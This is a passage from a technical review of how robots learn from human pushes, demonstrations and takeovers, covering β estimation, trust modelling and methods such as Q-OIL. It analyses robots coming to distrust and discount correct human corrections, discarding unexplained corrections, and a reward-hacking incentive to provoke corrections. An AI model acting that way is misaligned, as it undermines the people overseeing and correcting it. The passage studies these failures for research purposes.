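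new θ = old θ + α × w × (Φ of the deformed path − Φ of the planned path)

which is the earlier rule with an extra factor, w, between 0 and 1:

w = G₁ / (G₁ + G₀)

G₁ is the probability, given β, that the push is explainable, multiplied by how probable the change in features would be if the push were explainable. G₀ is the same product for an unexplainable push, where the robot treats the change in features as random variation around its planned path.

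In the earlier example, a push reduced the total height by 0.20, and with w = 1 the weight on height went from 0 to −0.20. If explainable and unexplainable pushes were equally common overall, but this value of β was nine times as common among the unexplainable ones, w would be about 0.1 and the weight would move to about −0.02. With w = 0, the weight would stay at 0.

The method needs careful tuning of one setting, which controls how much random variation the robot expects in the features when a push is unexplainable. If an engineer sets it much too high or much too low, G₀ shrinks towards zero and the robot goes back to learning fully from every push. Bobu and colleagues had no automatic way to choose this setting, so their method needs labelled pushes for calibration.

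### Tests with people

In the first test, twelve people guided a robot arm holding a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's three features were motion efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. When the researchers asked people to keep the cup away from the laptop, ten of the twelve demonstrations produced high confidence in the right objective. When people were asked to keep the cup away from their own bodies, for which the robot had no feature, the robot's belief spread over all the objectives at the lowest values of β.

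Another twelve people each corrected the arm with a single push. The researchers asked them to change the cup's height, its angle or its distance from the person, then calculated what β would have been if the robot had known about only some of these features. β was significantly higher when the robot knew about the relevant feature (p = 0.0017). Pushes about missing features gave values close to zero, while values for the other pushes ranged widely because some people push more accurately than others. The pushes about missing features still changed the known features noticeably, so a robot with a fixed β would have learned something false from them.

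The user study had a two-by-two design and twelve more participants. The robot used either a fixed β or an estimated one, and it either had or lacked the feature that people were trying to correct. In two of the four tasks the robot carried a cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. The researchers measured regret as the gap between the features of the ideal path and those of the path the arm took.

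| | Robot has the feature | Robot lacks the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Regret with estimated β, compared with fixed β | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) | Significantly lower (p = 0.001) |
| Distance θ moved while learning | No significant difference (p = 0.1584) | Significantly shorter (p = 0.0025) |

Participants also noticed less unintended learning when the robot estimated β (p = 0.0046), but they did not find that it understood the task better or came closer to doing what they wanted. This is to be expected, because a robot that recognises that it does not understand a correction avoids learning something false but still does not know what the person meant.

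All of these pushes were deliberate. According to the 2018 paper, someone whose push looks inefficient may have meant to correct something else, or possibly nothing at all. Someone who accidentally knocked the robot's arm sideways with an elbow would produce the same low β as the person protecting their body, and neither study measured whether the robot could tell the two apart.

### When the estimate misleads

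Bobu and colleagues also report two cases in which β, the robot's confidence estimate, was misleading. In the first, they again asked people to keep the cup away from their bodies, but from a different starting position. Some people chose paths that also stayed well away from the laptop. Because the robot had a laptop feature, it could explain these demonstrations as avoiding the laptop, and it assigned high confidence to that wrong objective. Other people took a short path near the laptop, and the robot correctly assigned low confidence to their demonstrations. When all twelve demonstrations were pooled, the robot's confidence fell, but it still slightly favored the laptop objective.

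The second failure involved a feature that the robot did have. The researchers had defined closeness to the table as the sum of the distances at every point on the path, so the best path lowers the cup immediately and keeps it just above the surface. Most people lowered it gradually, which is a sensible way to move a cup of coffee, but the robot interpreted this as noise. No objective stood out clearly after one such demonstration, although the right one did after all twelve.

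More data helped in both cases, because a wrong objective is less likely to fit many different inputs than to fit one. However, Bobu and colleagues regard the first kind of failure as a fundamental limit, because the more objectives a robot can consider, the more likely one of them is to fit a given input by chance. They also acknowledge that a low β could mean either a poor set of objectives or a poor model of how people act. The gradual lowering of the cup is an example of the latter, since the people and the robot had the same objective and the robot was wrong only about how the people would show it.

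### Ask, discard or average

Bobu and colleagues suggest several ways a robot could respond to a low β. A robot working with a person on a shared task could stop and ask for clarification. One that works near a person and receives occasional corrections could ignore those it can't explain and carry on. A robot could also keep its whole belief and choose the path with the best expected result, possibly giving more weight to the objectives in which it has most confidence.

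The last option becomes the second when β is close to zero for every objective. At β = 0, a push carries no information, so the robot's belief about θ and its plan don't change. The scaled learning rule approximates this kind of planning. In the user study, it protected the robot from learning the wrong things by making it act more as though nobody had pushed.

Discarding the correction is the dangerous response, because a correction about a missing feature may be the most important one the person makes. Suppose the robot has features only for height and tilt, and someone pushes its arm sideways because it is about to carry hot coffee over a child. Judged by those features, the push wastes a lot of effort, so β is low. If the robot dismisses the push, the arm returns to its path and carries the coffee over the child. Bobu and colleagues suggest discarding such corrections for robots that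 operate close to people, but that is where an unexplained push could well be about someone's physical safety.

The earlier penalties, 10 for ignoring a real correction and 1 for yielding needlessly, also count against ignoring an unexplained push. Even if only one in five such pushes is a real correction, ignoring one has an expected penalty of 2, compared with 0.8 for yielding. Asking the person is better still if the penalty for asking is below 0.8 and they answer correctly and in time.

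As in the crowded kitchen, the robot can yield to the push without changing θ. It doesn't need to understand the push, because it needs no features to bend its path in the direction of a force. The person would have to push again on the next carry, but the coffee would not pass over the child on this one.

The robot should also keep a record of the push. Accidents tend to come from different directions at different points on the route, whereas a missing feature should produce similar pushes in similar places. Five sideways pushes at the same spot are unlikely to be five accidents, but a robot that discards each one separately will never find the pattern. A robot that instead carries its low estimate of β over to the next push may come to discount that person's corrections in general.

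### Handing over control

Zurek and colleagues use the same signal to give the person more influence. Their operator steers the arm continuously through a keyboard, and the robot blends its own motion with the operator's. The operator's share of control is

min(1, 1/β)

where β is the robot's confidence in the objective it considers most likely. At β = 4, the operator supplies a quarter of the motion and the robot the rest. At 1 or below, the operator has full control.

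Eleven people tried this on a simulated arm. When the robot knew the task, the method did no worse than standard assistance, which fixes β at 1. When the task was new to the robot, people made smaller errors and pressed fewer keys with the method than with standard assistance, which kept pulling the arm towards a target they didn't want. Each person then demonstrated each new task five times so that the robot could learn it. After that, the harder task, pouring from a cup, took less effort with the robot's help than without it.

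This response works well when an operator is clearly steering on purpose. It would be riskier for the arm with the mug, because a robot that gives up control whenever it is confused would also do so when an elbow bumps it. Zurek and colleagues add that a very clumsy operator doing a familiar task could look like someone attempting a new one. The robot would then stop helping the person who most needed help.

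### Teaching the missing feature

None of these responses teaches the robot what the push meant. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), the robot sets out to learn a new feature when β falls below a threshold. It asks the person for "feature traces", short movements from a place where the feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach distance from a laptop, the person starts with the robot's arm above the laptop and moves it away until they are comfortable with the distance, then repeats this from other heights and in other directions.

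A neural network learns the feature from the order of positions along each trace. For any two positions, the model gives the probability that the first has the higher feature value as

exp(φ(first)) / (exp(φ(first)) + exp(φ(second)))

and training adjusts φ so that earlier positions in a trace usually score higher than later ones. Every pair of positions counts as a comparison, so a trace with 39 positions, the average in one of their experiments, supplies 741 of them. The method also assumes that all traces start at about the same high value and end at about the same low one, unless the person gives other values.

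The robot then adds the feature to its list with a weight of zero and goes back to the push it could not explain, which it must have kept for this purpose. When it applies the ordinary learning rule with the new feature included, it learns to stay away from the laptop instead of learning to lower the mug.

With data from an expert, the method learned objectives closer to the true ones than a neural network trained on complete demonstrations did, regardless of the amount of data. Twelve people with technical backgrounds then taught three features in a simulator, with ten traces per feature. Their features were much better than untrained ones and not significantly worse than the expert's (p = 0.0964). In a later version, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), people also teach features one by one before they demonstrate the whole task.

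However, the researchers had told participants which features to teach. Someone who has just pushed the robot's arm away on instinct may find it harder to say what was wrong, and may not know how to demonstrate an abstract concern such as comfort. The method also assumes that any push that triggers a question was a correction. After an accidental push, the robot would ask the person to teach it a missing feature when none was missing. That is a smaller mistake than ignoring a real correction, since the person can decline, but frequent accidents would make the requests tiresome.

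### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

A trace can be as ambiguous as a push. If a cup stands beside the laptop, moving the arm away from one also moves it away from the other. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) lets the person keep the robot's path fixed and rearrange the objects until the path is acceptable. If moving only the laptop is enough, the cup can't have been the problem.

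They tested this in a scene where the robot had to avoid a laptop but not the cup next to it. From traces of the arm's movement, all of their models learned to avoid the area where the two objects had stood, rather than the laptop itself. From traces in which the laptop moved, one model learned roughly the right feature, while two others learned to avoid too wide an area. The successful model relied on hand-built descriptions of how the gripper relates to each object. The researchers made all the traces themselves, so it is unclear whether other people would think of correcting a robot by moving objects in the scene. Still, the method addresses the correlation that led to the robot's mistake in the 2020 experiments, a problem that a better estimate of β would not have fixed.

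### Asking about a particular feature

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes how a robot that stops to ask can choose its question. The robot gives each feature its own β, which represents how carefully a person attended to that feature while demonstrating. If someone keeps a mug upright in every demonstration but passes the laptop at varying distances, the robot can't tell whether they don't care about the distance or were concentrating on keeping the mug upright. It therefore names the feature it is unsure about and asks for more demonstrations.

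Twelve people gave demonstrations to a real robot arm under three conditions, in which the robot named the feature, showed its current behaviour, or only asked for more demonstrations. On a scale where the full range of possible reward is 1, the learned objective improved by 0.021 when the robot named the feature and got worse by 0.016 and 0.018 in the other two conditions. Naming the feature did not significantly reduce people's workload, and as many people preferred seeing the robot's behaviour as hearing it name the feature.

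The gain depended on how the robot used the answers. Because it had asked about one feature, it could assign a high β to that feature in the new demonstrations and a low β to the rest. When it gave all features equal weight, the objective got worse by 0.017 even after an explanation. A good question therefore helps partly because the robot knows which feature the answer is about, which it doesn't know when a person pushes it unprompted.

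Answering a robot's questions with demonstrations is laborious. In a second paper, *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) have the robot show two paths that differ in the uncertain feature and ask which is better. The robot keeps what it learned about features that people demonstrated well, starts over on the uncertain ones, and assumes that features a language model considers irrelevant have weights near zero. In simulation, starting from these beliefs led to results up to 30.8% better than standard preference learning when the robot could ask only a few questions.

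Both methods choose their questions from a list of candidate features, so if distance from children is not on the list, the robot will never ask about it. The second method can also miss a feature that is on the list. The robot tells people to concentrate on the uncertain features and assumes their answers carry no information about the others. If the language model has wrongly dismissed a feature, those answers cannot correct the mistake.

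### Features from a sentence

A spoken explanation can name something that isn't on any list of features. FLEX, the system in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), gives a language model the person's correction and the robot's current features. The model assesses whether those features account for the correction. If they don't, it proposes a new feature and writes the code to compute it. It can also broaden a feature, for example from laptops to all electronics, and remove features that seem irrelevant. The robot still learns the feature weights from demonstrations.

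In seven simulated navigation problems, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00, where 1 is the best possible behaviour. A method that could only add features scored between 0.59 and 1.00, and did worst when the robot needed to broaden a feature or to add one and remove another. Twelve people who typed corrections to a simulated arm also rated FLEX better at understanding what they intended. But the researchers had told them what to want, and had chosen widely shared preferences, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. FLEX relies on the language model's common sense, and the researchers say it breaks down when a preference is personal or counterintuitive. Designers are also least likely to have anticipated these preferences.

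FLEX has no step for deciding that a correction was a mistake, so a careless remark can add a feature as easily as a considered one. Extra features also make it harder to recognise the next unexplained push. A robot with features for height, tilt, laptops, cups and people will find an objective that fits almost any knock to its arm, so β will be high for accidents as well as corrections. Removing features keeps the list short, but if the language model removes one that somebody cares about, the robot will again be unable to explain that person's pushes.

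## How can an agent come to distrust a person who is right?

Bobu and colleagues estimated β separately for each push, so a bad estimate affected only one lesson. A robot that works with the same person every day could instead keep a running estimate of that person's reliability, and give less weight to someone who often knocks the arm by accident. But the robot rarely finds out which pushes were right. It has to judge them by its own beliefs about the task, so a person who disagrees with it will look unreliable.

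Suppose the robot gives a probability of 0.99 to objective A, under which the mug is already at the right height, and 0.01 to objective B, under which the person wants it lower. It also treats the person as equally likely to be reliable, pushing towards the true objective 95% of the time, or random, doing so 50% of the time. The person then pushes the mug down, towards B.

| Objective and person | Probability before | Chance of this push | Probability after |
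|---|---|---|---|
| A, reliable | 0.495 | 0.05 | 0.089 |
| A, random | 0.495 | 0.50 | 0.886 |
| B, reliable | 0.005 | 0.95 | 0.017 |
| B, random | 0.005 | 0.50 | 0.009 |

The probability that the person is random has risen from 0.50 to 0.89, while the probability of B has risen only to 0.03. The robot's arithmetic is correct. If A really is true in 99 out of 100 such situations, most downward pushes do come from random people. But an unjustified 0.99 is a problem, because the robot uses it to judge the person who could correct it.

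If the person keeps pushing the mug down, the robot eventually switches to B, provided B is on its list. The last column shows a robot with only A on its list.

| Pushes towards B | Probability of B | Probability that the person is random | The same, if B is not on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.9999 |
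| 7 | 0.48 | 0.53 | almost 1 |
| 8 | 0.63 | 0.37 | almost 1 |

For the first robot, the competing explanations are "A, random" and "B, reliable". Each push multiplies the odds in favour of the second by 0.95/0.5, or 1.9, so it takes eight pushes to overcome starting odds of 99 to 1 against it. If the robot started with 0.999 confidence in A, it would take eleven, and few people would push a robot's arm that often before taking the mug themselves.

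With each push, the second robot's odds that the person is pushing at random grow tenfold, so the more consistently the person corrects it, the more it distrusts them. A confident agent explains disagreement by concluding that the person is unreliable, and repeated corrections fix this only if the agent was able to consider the right answer.

### Trust that depends on agreement

People also judge a speaker by whether the claim fits what they already believe. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024), in *Knowledge through social networks*, give the example of someone who tells you the Earth is flat. You might become very slightly more inclined to believe it, but you would also think less of the speaker. They call this belief-based updating and compare it with assuming that every source is right 66% of the time.

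In their simulations, agents started undecided about a claim and received evidence of varying quality. The two strategies led to about equally accurate beliefs. But among agents that did not communicate, only those that adjusted their trust became polarised, with some almost certain the claim was true and others almost certain it was false. Two robots that adjust their trust could likewise draw opposite conclusions about the same household. The simulated agents had an advantage over the robot with the mug, since none started out 99% sure of a wrong answer.

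Fixed trust would have helped that robot. Before the first push, it expected a person to push towards the true objective 72.5% of the time, the average of 95% and 50%. If it had kept that figure, its probability for B would have passed one half at the fifth push instead of the eighth. A robot with fixed trust responds to the first push in the same way, but the robot that adjusts its trust discounts the second push because of the first.

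Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, prove when this kind of reasoning reinforces what an agent already believes. Their agent has been told how accurate a source is but also considers an alternative account of it. In their example, a student suspects that her adviser's feedback is less accurate than the adviser says. If she is confident that her research is strong, unfavourable feedback makes her doubt the adviser's accuracy, so she discounts the criticism. When the source is as accurate as stated, such an agent becomes more confident on average in any sufficiently strong belief. The degree of distrust affects the size of this bias but not its direction.

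The mug example shows the same drift. Suppose A is true 99% of the time and the person is reliable. A robot that knew both facts would, on average, still give A a probability of 0.990 after one push. The robot that only half trusts the person gives A a probability of 0.995 on average, so it becomes overconfident even though its starting belief about the objective was correct.

### What behaviour alone cannot settle

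More observation can't separate what people want from how they err. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as an objective and a "planner", which turns the objective into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. They prove that for any behaviour and any objective, some planner produces that behaviour from that objective. Such a planner always exists because one can be defined to produce the observed behaviour whatever the objective is.

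Someone who always pushes the mug down may want it low and be good at getting what they want. They could just as well want it high and always push the wrong way, or have no preference and push out of habit. All three explanations predict the same pushes, so even a robot that knew the person's behaviour perfectly could not tell which one is true.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do with such ties, doesn't work here. Reversing both the objective and the planner gives an account about as simple as the original, and accounts like "pushes out of habit" are among the simplest. They also argue, without a formal proof, that any account people would find reasonable is more complicated, because it has to describe human biases in detail. They conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions", assumptions about what people want or how they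 reason that it cannot get from observation.

The eight-push example contained such an assumption, because it left out contrary people, who push towards the wrong objective 95% of the time. A contrary person who wants A behaves exactly like a reliable person who wants B. If the robot considers both kinds equally likely, the probability of B stays at 0.01 however many pushes the robot receives. If it gives contrary people a probability of only 0.001 and divides the rest equally between reliable and random people, the probability of B can rise, but never above about 0.83.

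Some systems allow for contrary people. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) estimates a β between −1 and 1 for each crowdworker who compares pairs of items, where a negative β means the worker deliberately gives wrong answers. In its model, the probability of an answer depends only on β multiplied by the difference in value between the items. Doubling all the values and halving every β therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged. So does reversing the sign of every value and every β, which makes honest workers look deliberately wrong and the best item look like the worst. The paper fixes the scale by normalizing the values, but this doesn't fix the signs, so something else has to favour the solution in which most workers are honest.

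*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) makes a teacher's reliability, β, depend on their circumstances and lets it fall below zero. Negative values are useful when some teachers are hostile. They are risky for a robot arm, because a robot that gave a person a negative β would treat a push down as a reason to carry the mug higher.

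### What a wrong model of people costs

Most real mistakes come from biases, such as planning only a little way ahead or overestimating how much control one has, and are neither random nor perverse. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with several such biases and tested how well a learner could infer their objectives. When the learner assumed that a biased person's mistakes were random noise, it sometimes inferred the objectives less accurately than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its starting beliefs.

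One of their simulated people could reach either a small reward nearby or a larger one further away, but planned only a few steps ahead and went for the small one. The noisily rational learner inferred that the larger reward couldn't be worth much more. A robot could make the same error with someone who pushes the mug down only when it is about to pass over a laptop. The robot might conclude that they didn't mind the height before then, when they hadn't looked that far ahead.

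Chan and colleagues also found that it was often enough for the learner to assume the right type of bias, even if it was wrong about the strength. A bias can even make behaviour more informative. In a driving simulation with four possible objectives, far-sighted drivers behaved much the same under all of them, so watching them removed almost none of the learner's uncertainty about the objective. Short-sighted drivers behaved differently under different objectives, and watching them removed about half of that uncertainty, provided the learner knew they were short-sighted.

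How accurate does the model have to be? Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove one discouraging result and one encouraging one. The first is that an arbitrarily small error in the model can lead to a very large error in the inferred objective. Their construction is contrived, because it alters the person's behaviour at exactly the acts that the learner happens to observe. The second result rules out such cases by assuming that behaviour changes smoothly with the objective, in a sense they call strong log-concavity. Then, on average,

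squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × error in the model of the person

where the constant c is larger when behaviour depends more sharply on θ. The model's error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

Hong and colleagues tested this with ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers made the learner's model of the players more accurate, the learner's estimate of where they were trying to land improved steadily. This is compatible with Chan and colleagues' finding, since a bound proportional to the model's error still allows a large mistake when the model is badly wrong.

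However, the bound assumes that the learner can represent the true objective. A better model of people would not help the robot that knows only A, because no such model could add B to the robot's list. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) adds that no realistic model of human behaviour will ever be free of error.

A person can also be careful and reliable but misinformed. Someone may push the mug down because they think it is full when it is empty. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) shows that a learner can sometimes infer such a person's true objective if it knows what they believe. Its example is an evaluator who rates pieces of code without noticing a security flaw in one of them. If the robot knew that the person couldn't see into the mug, it could learn that they want full mugs carried low, instead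 of concluding that they push at random.

### Calibrating on tasks with known answers

The most direct way to stop the robot judging people by its own opinions is to test them on tasks where it knows the answer. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* tells people which objective to pursue, records what they do, and chooses the β that makes their behaviour most probable. In one study, seven people moved through a simulated grid with slippery controls, which made it hard to demonstrate a route but easy to compare two. The fitted β gave better estimates of the objective from demonstrations than a default of 1, and did no worse with comparisons. Fitting β also helped with simulated people who were short-sighted, but not with overly optimistic ones, whose behaviour didn't resemble noise.

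In the mug example, the robot could ask the person to guide the arm to a marked height five times. If they get it right every time, the probability that they are reliable rises from 0.50 to 0.96. B then passes 0.50 at the third push instead of the eighth.

Calibration alone does little for the robot that knows only A. Even if the person has passed the test, after three pushes the robot assigns a probability of 0.98 to the person being random. It would do better to hold its estimate fixed after the test. The probability that a reliable person who wanted A would push the mug down eight times in a row is about 4 in 100 billion, so a robot that saw this could infer that its list of objectives is incomplete. This helps with the ambiguity in the previous section, where a low β could mean either an unreliable person or a missing objective. A missing objective becomes much more likely if the person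 has already passed a test.

A calibration test can mislead the robot if people concentrate during it and become careless later. Suppose a person passes and then pushes at random. Three downward pushes in a row are now enough to teach the robot B, and the chance that the person's first three pushes all go down is one in eight. Without the calibration, the robot would have needed eight in a row, which has a chance of one in 256. The test also takes time and requires the person to act on an objective that isn't their own, which the researchers acknowledge may be difficult outside the laboratory.

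### A floor under β

An engineer can also forbid the robot to treat anyone as completely random. Suppose it must assume that everyone pushes towards the true objective at least 60% of the time. The probability of B then passes one half at the sixth push. This floor matters more if the robot has already settled on β = 0 for someone, because nothing that person does could otherwise change its beliefs about the objective. With the floor, each push multiplies the odds of B by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so twelve consistent pushes will overcome odds of 99 to 1 against B.

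A softer version starts with a favourable opinion of the person that only substantial evidence can overturn. *E³mo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark built on human judgements of emotion, gives each annotator's reliability a starting distribution with an average of 0.83. If reliability were the share of correct answers, this would be like having already seen ten right answers and two wrong ones from each annotator. An annotator with only a few odd answers therefore keeps most of their influence.

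A floor on β appears to conflict with the advice in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* to err on the side of a low β. That advice assumes that the robot starts with no preference among objectives, so a low β leaves it undecided and it hedges. The robot with the mug starts 99% sure of A, so a low β leaves it 99% sure. A robot that discounts the person's input relies on its prior belief instead, so the advice is safe only when that belief is itself uncertain.

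If the person really is random, the floor makes the robot learn from noise. Upward and downward pushes cancel out on average, but one direction can get ahead by chance. The robot will believe B once downward pushes outnumber upward ones by twelve, which has about a one in three chance of happening within the first 144 pushes. A higher floor would let people the robot had wrongly ignored correct it faster, but it would also make the robot learn from noise more often.

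### Separate values for separate kinds of input

Someone may be clumsy when pushing a robot's arm but precise when answering a question. If the robot keeps a single β for that person, their clumsy pushes will also reduce the weight it gives to their answers. With separate values, a person whose pushes the robot has learned to ignore can still correct it by speaking. Separate values also help the robot choose what to ask for. In the grid study, fitting β to each type of feedback helped especially when the robot could choose between requesting a demonstration and a comparison.

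Estimating a separate value for each kind of input leaves less evidence for each estimate, so the robot has to discover a person's carelessness again with every kind. Choosing whom to ask creates a further risk. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) estimates a β for each teacher and weighs how informative their answers will be against the cost of asking. If a teacher's estimate were too low, the robot would ask them less often and so have fewer chances to correct it.

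### Agreement among several people

If five people each push the mug down once, the probability of B passes one half at the fifth push, compared with the eighth when one person does all the pushing. The robot may suspect that the first person is acting at random, but this gives it little reason to suspect the next. Agreement between people can also show the robot that it is missing an objective. A robot that knows only A would consider each of the five people probably random, but the chance that five random people would all push down is only 1 in 32.

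In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026), Huang, Zong and colleagues use agreement among annotators to train language models. Several people vote on which of two responses is better. The method estimates the correct answers from the votes, scores each annotator against those answers, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. It then gives more weight in training to comparisons on which reliable annotators agree. If the annotators are equally reliable, one natural setting gives a 5–0 vote a weight of 0.88 and a 3–2 vote 0.51. The weight is never below one half, so even an evenly split vote has some influence.

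Shejole and colleagues tested this kind of estimation on about 250,000 judgements of which of two faces was older. With the original workers, it ordered 79.21% of pairs correctly, barely better than the 79.01% of a method that trusted everyone equally. The advantage became large when they added simulated spammers, who made up as much as 44.4% of the workforce. In other tests, the benefit shrank or disappeared when there were few answers for estimating each worker's reliability. The face data had about 61 judgements per worker, and a household robot may receive far fewer corrections from each person.

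Relying on agreement can also lead the robot to distrust a person who is right, this time because they disagree with the majority rather than with the robot's prior belief. If four careless people copy one another's mistake, or all wrongly think the mug is empty, the fifth person, who has looked inside, gets the low score. The calculation with five people assumed that they judged independently, which members of one household often don't.

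People may also want different things. Huang and colleagues assume that each comparison has one underlying answer, whereas *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) gives each annotator their own objective, built from a small set of shared components. A robot designed this way could carry one person's mug low and another's high without treating either person as unreliable. But if one of them is careless, the robot may mistake their accidents for a preference and carry their mug accordingly.

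## What do policies learn from the moments when people take over?

A push gives the robot a force and a direction. In a takeover, a person who has been watching the robot takes the controls, steers it for a while and hands control back, so the robot records a whole stretch of corrected behaviour. Most systems that learn from takeovers train a policy, usually a neural network that turns what the robot senses into its next action, without keeping a list of objectives or estimating β. How much of a takeover counts as correction and how much as noise then depends on how the training rule weights the recording.

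Suppose someone supervises the arm with the mug through a joystick. When the arm drifts towards a shelf, they take over, steer around it and let go. The recording contains three signals: when the person stepped in, what they did while in control, and when they left the arm alone.

Early methods each relied on some of these signals. HG-DAgger (Kelly et al., 2019) trains the policy to copy the person's actions during takeovers. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) points out that HG-DAgger ignores when the person chose to step in, so the policy can learn to recover from mistakes without learning to avoid them. RLIF (2024) treats each takeover as a penalty and uses reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves its score by trial and error, to make takeovers rarer. Expert Intervention Learning (EIL, 2020) also uses the periods without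 takeovers, marking situations just before a takeover as bad and undisturbed ones as good.

### When people step in

Penalizing the robot's last action before a takeover makes sense if that action caused the takeover. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, tested this with eight people who supervised a simulated arm as it learned three tasks, producing about 200,000 recorded steps. The researchers separately trained a reference policy for each task to estimate the value of every situation, which is higher the sooner the robot could reach the goal from there.

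The robot's latest action was about as good just before takeovers as at other times. The difference lay in the preceding stretch, during which the value had levelled off or fallen. The researchers therefore modelled a takeover as more likely when

value now − value k steps ago < δ

On held-out recordings, this rule caught 61% of takeovers, compared with 45% for a rule based on the latest action. But only 17.5% of the moments it flagged were takeovers, so most of the timing remains unexplained. The set-up may also have contributed to the finding, since participants stepped in when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress.

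If an action several steps back caused the takeover, penalizing the last action punishes the wrong one. Late takeovers make this worse. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) gives the example of a robot that veers off its path, where someone takes over just before it hits a tree. The policy learns to dodge trees, but not to stay on the path. In the paper's experiment with a simulated expert supervising a walking humanoid, HG-DAgger scored 4,165 when trained on prompt takeovers and 3,343 when trained on the same amount of data with late ones.

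The timing of a takeover also depends on the supervisor's experience. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices stepped in significantly earlier than experienced operators, who waited until the robot was closer to failing. An early takeover can therefore reflect the supervisor's inexperience as much as the robot's behaviour.

Recordings from real roads show that drivers take over for many different reasons. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of cars with driver assistance. They removed unclear cases and those in which the driver was about to turn, change lanes or stop at a light, which left 6,206. Many of the 62% they removed give little information about how well the system was keeping its lane or its distance.

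The danger often peaks after the person has taken over. In 2,031 of the remaining cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the driver took control. In 78.5% of these, the time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after the takeover than in the five seconds before. A learner that labels everything before a takeover as bad and everything after it as good would often label the most dangerous moment good.

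### What people do while in control

Teegavarapu and colleagues also compared each corrective action with what the robot would have done. The person's action had the higher value in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant. After a corrective action, reaching the goal took on average 3.16 times as many steps as after the best available action, compared with 1.91 times when people demonstrated the task from the beginning. In 30.1% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from the goal.

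People do worse in takeovers partly because they start from an awkward situation. *ROVE* (2026) describes operators who control a humanoid robot with their own body movements. Even skilled operators hesitate or pull their hands back just after taking over, while they adapt to the robot's posture. A policy trained with HG-DAgger copied this hesitation and did worse than one trained on demonstrations alone. The paper's method estimates which parts of a recording lead towards success and favours those. Over three rounds of training, its success rate at erasing a whiteboard rose from 45% to 80%.

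The end of a takeover can also mislead a policy. In *AutoIntervene* (2026), people who decided when to hand back control sometimes kept it after the robot had recovered, and the extra recording diluted the correction. When a person only nudges the controls, the recorded action is still partly the robot's. *Who Taught the Robot That?* (2026) models a nudge as a blend, so if the person moves the robot's action 30% of the way towards their own choice, the result is still 70% the robot's, and a policy that copies it is mostly copying itself.

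But a low value doesn't prove that the person made a mistake. The reference policies in the *Q-OIL* study earned reward only for completing the task. Steering a mug the long way round a laptop counts as a poor action because the reward doesn't account for the laptop. Some people also planned to do the task differently from the robot, such as by grasping an object from the left when the policy had learned to grasp it from the right.

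### When nobody steps in

As in the shape-sorting study, supervisors who don't intervene don't always approve of what the robot is doing. They may be distracted, or trust the robot to recover from small mistakes. Zhu and colleagues tested this on a simulated highway with human supervisors, who often reacted late. EIL, which counts driving without interventions as good, produced the fastest policy, but that policy crashed or left the road in every test.

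Their alternative asks the supervisor to grade each takeover afterwards, from 1 (a minor mistake) to 4 (too late to prevent a crash). The learner uses these grades to estimate how strict the supervisor was. It treats an undisturbed stretch as better than one that led to a takeover only if the supervisor was at least as strict during the undisturbed stretch. The resulting policy crashed or left the road in 34% of tests, compared with 85% for HG-DAgger. With much rougher grades, the figure was 58%, so the method depends on people judging fairly well how late they took over.

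### Corrections as soft guidance

Takeovers are often clumsy but still somewhat informative, so Teegavarapu and colleagues treat them as suggestions for what the robot should try. Their method, Q-OIL, gives the robot a small bonus for each step of a takeover, on top of its reward for completing the task. If following a suggestion turns out badly, the task reward can outweigh the bonus.

A robot rewarded for being corrected has an incentive to provoke corrections. Reinforcement learning credits later rewards to the actions that led to them, including the mistake that made the person step in. With the researchers' bonus of 0.025 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, a takeover lasting 40 steps would be worth about 0.83 to the robot, nearly as much as the reward of 1 for finishing the task.

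Q-OIL prevents this by keeping two estimates of value:

task value = task reward + 0.99 × task value of the next situation

guiding value = task reward + bonus + 0.99 × task value of the next situation

The robot uses the guiding value to choose its actions. The last term of both equations is the task value, so the bonus counts only at the step where the person was in control and does not carry back to the mistake before it. The policy also copies the person's actions, but with a weight of only 0.1.

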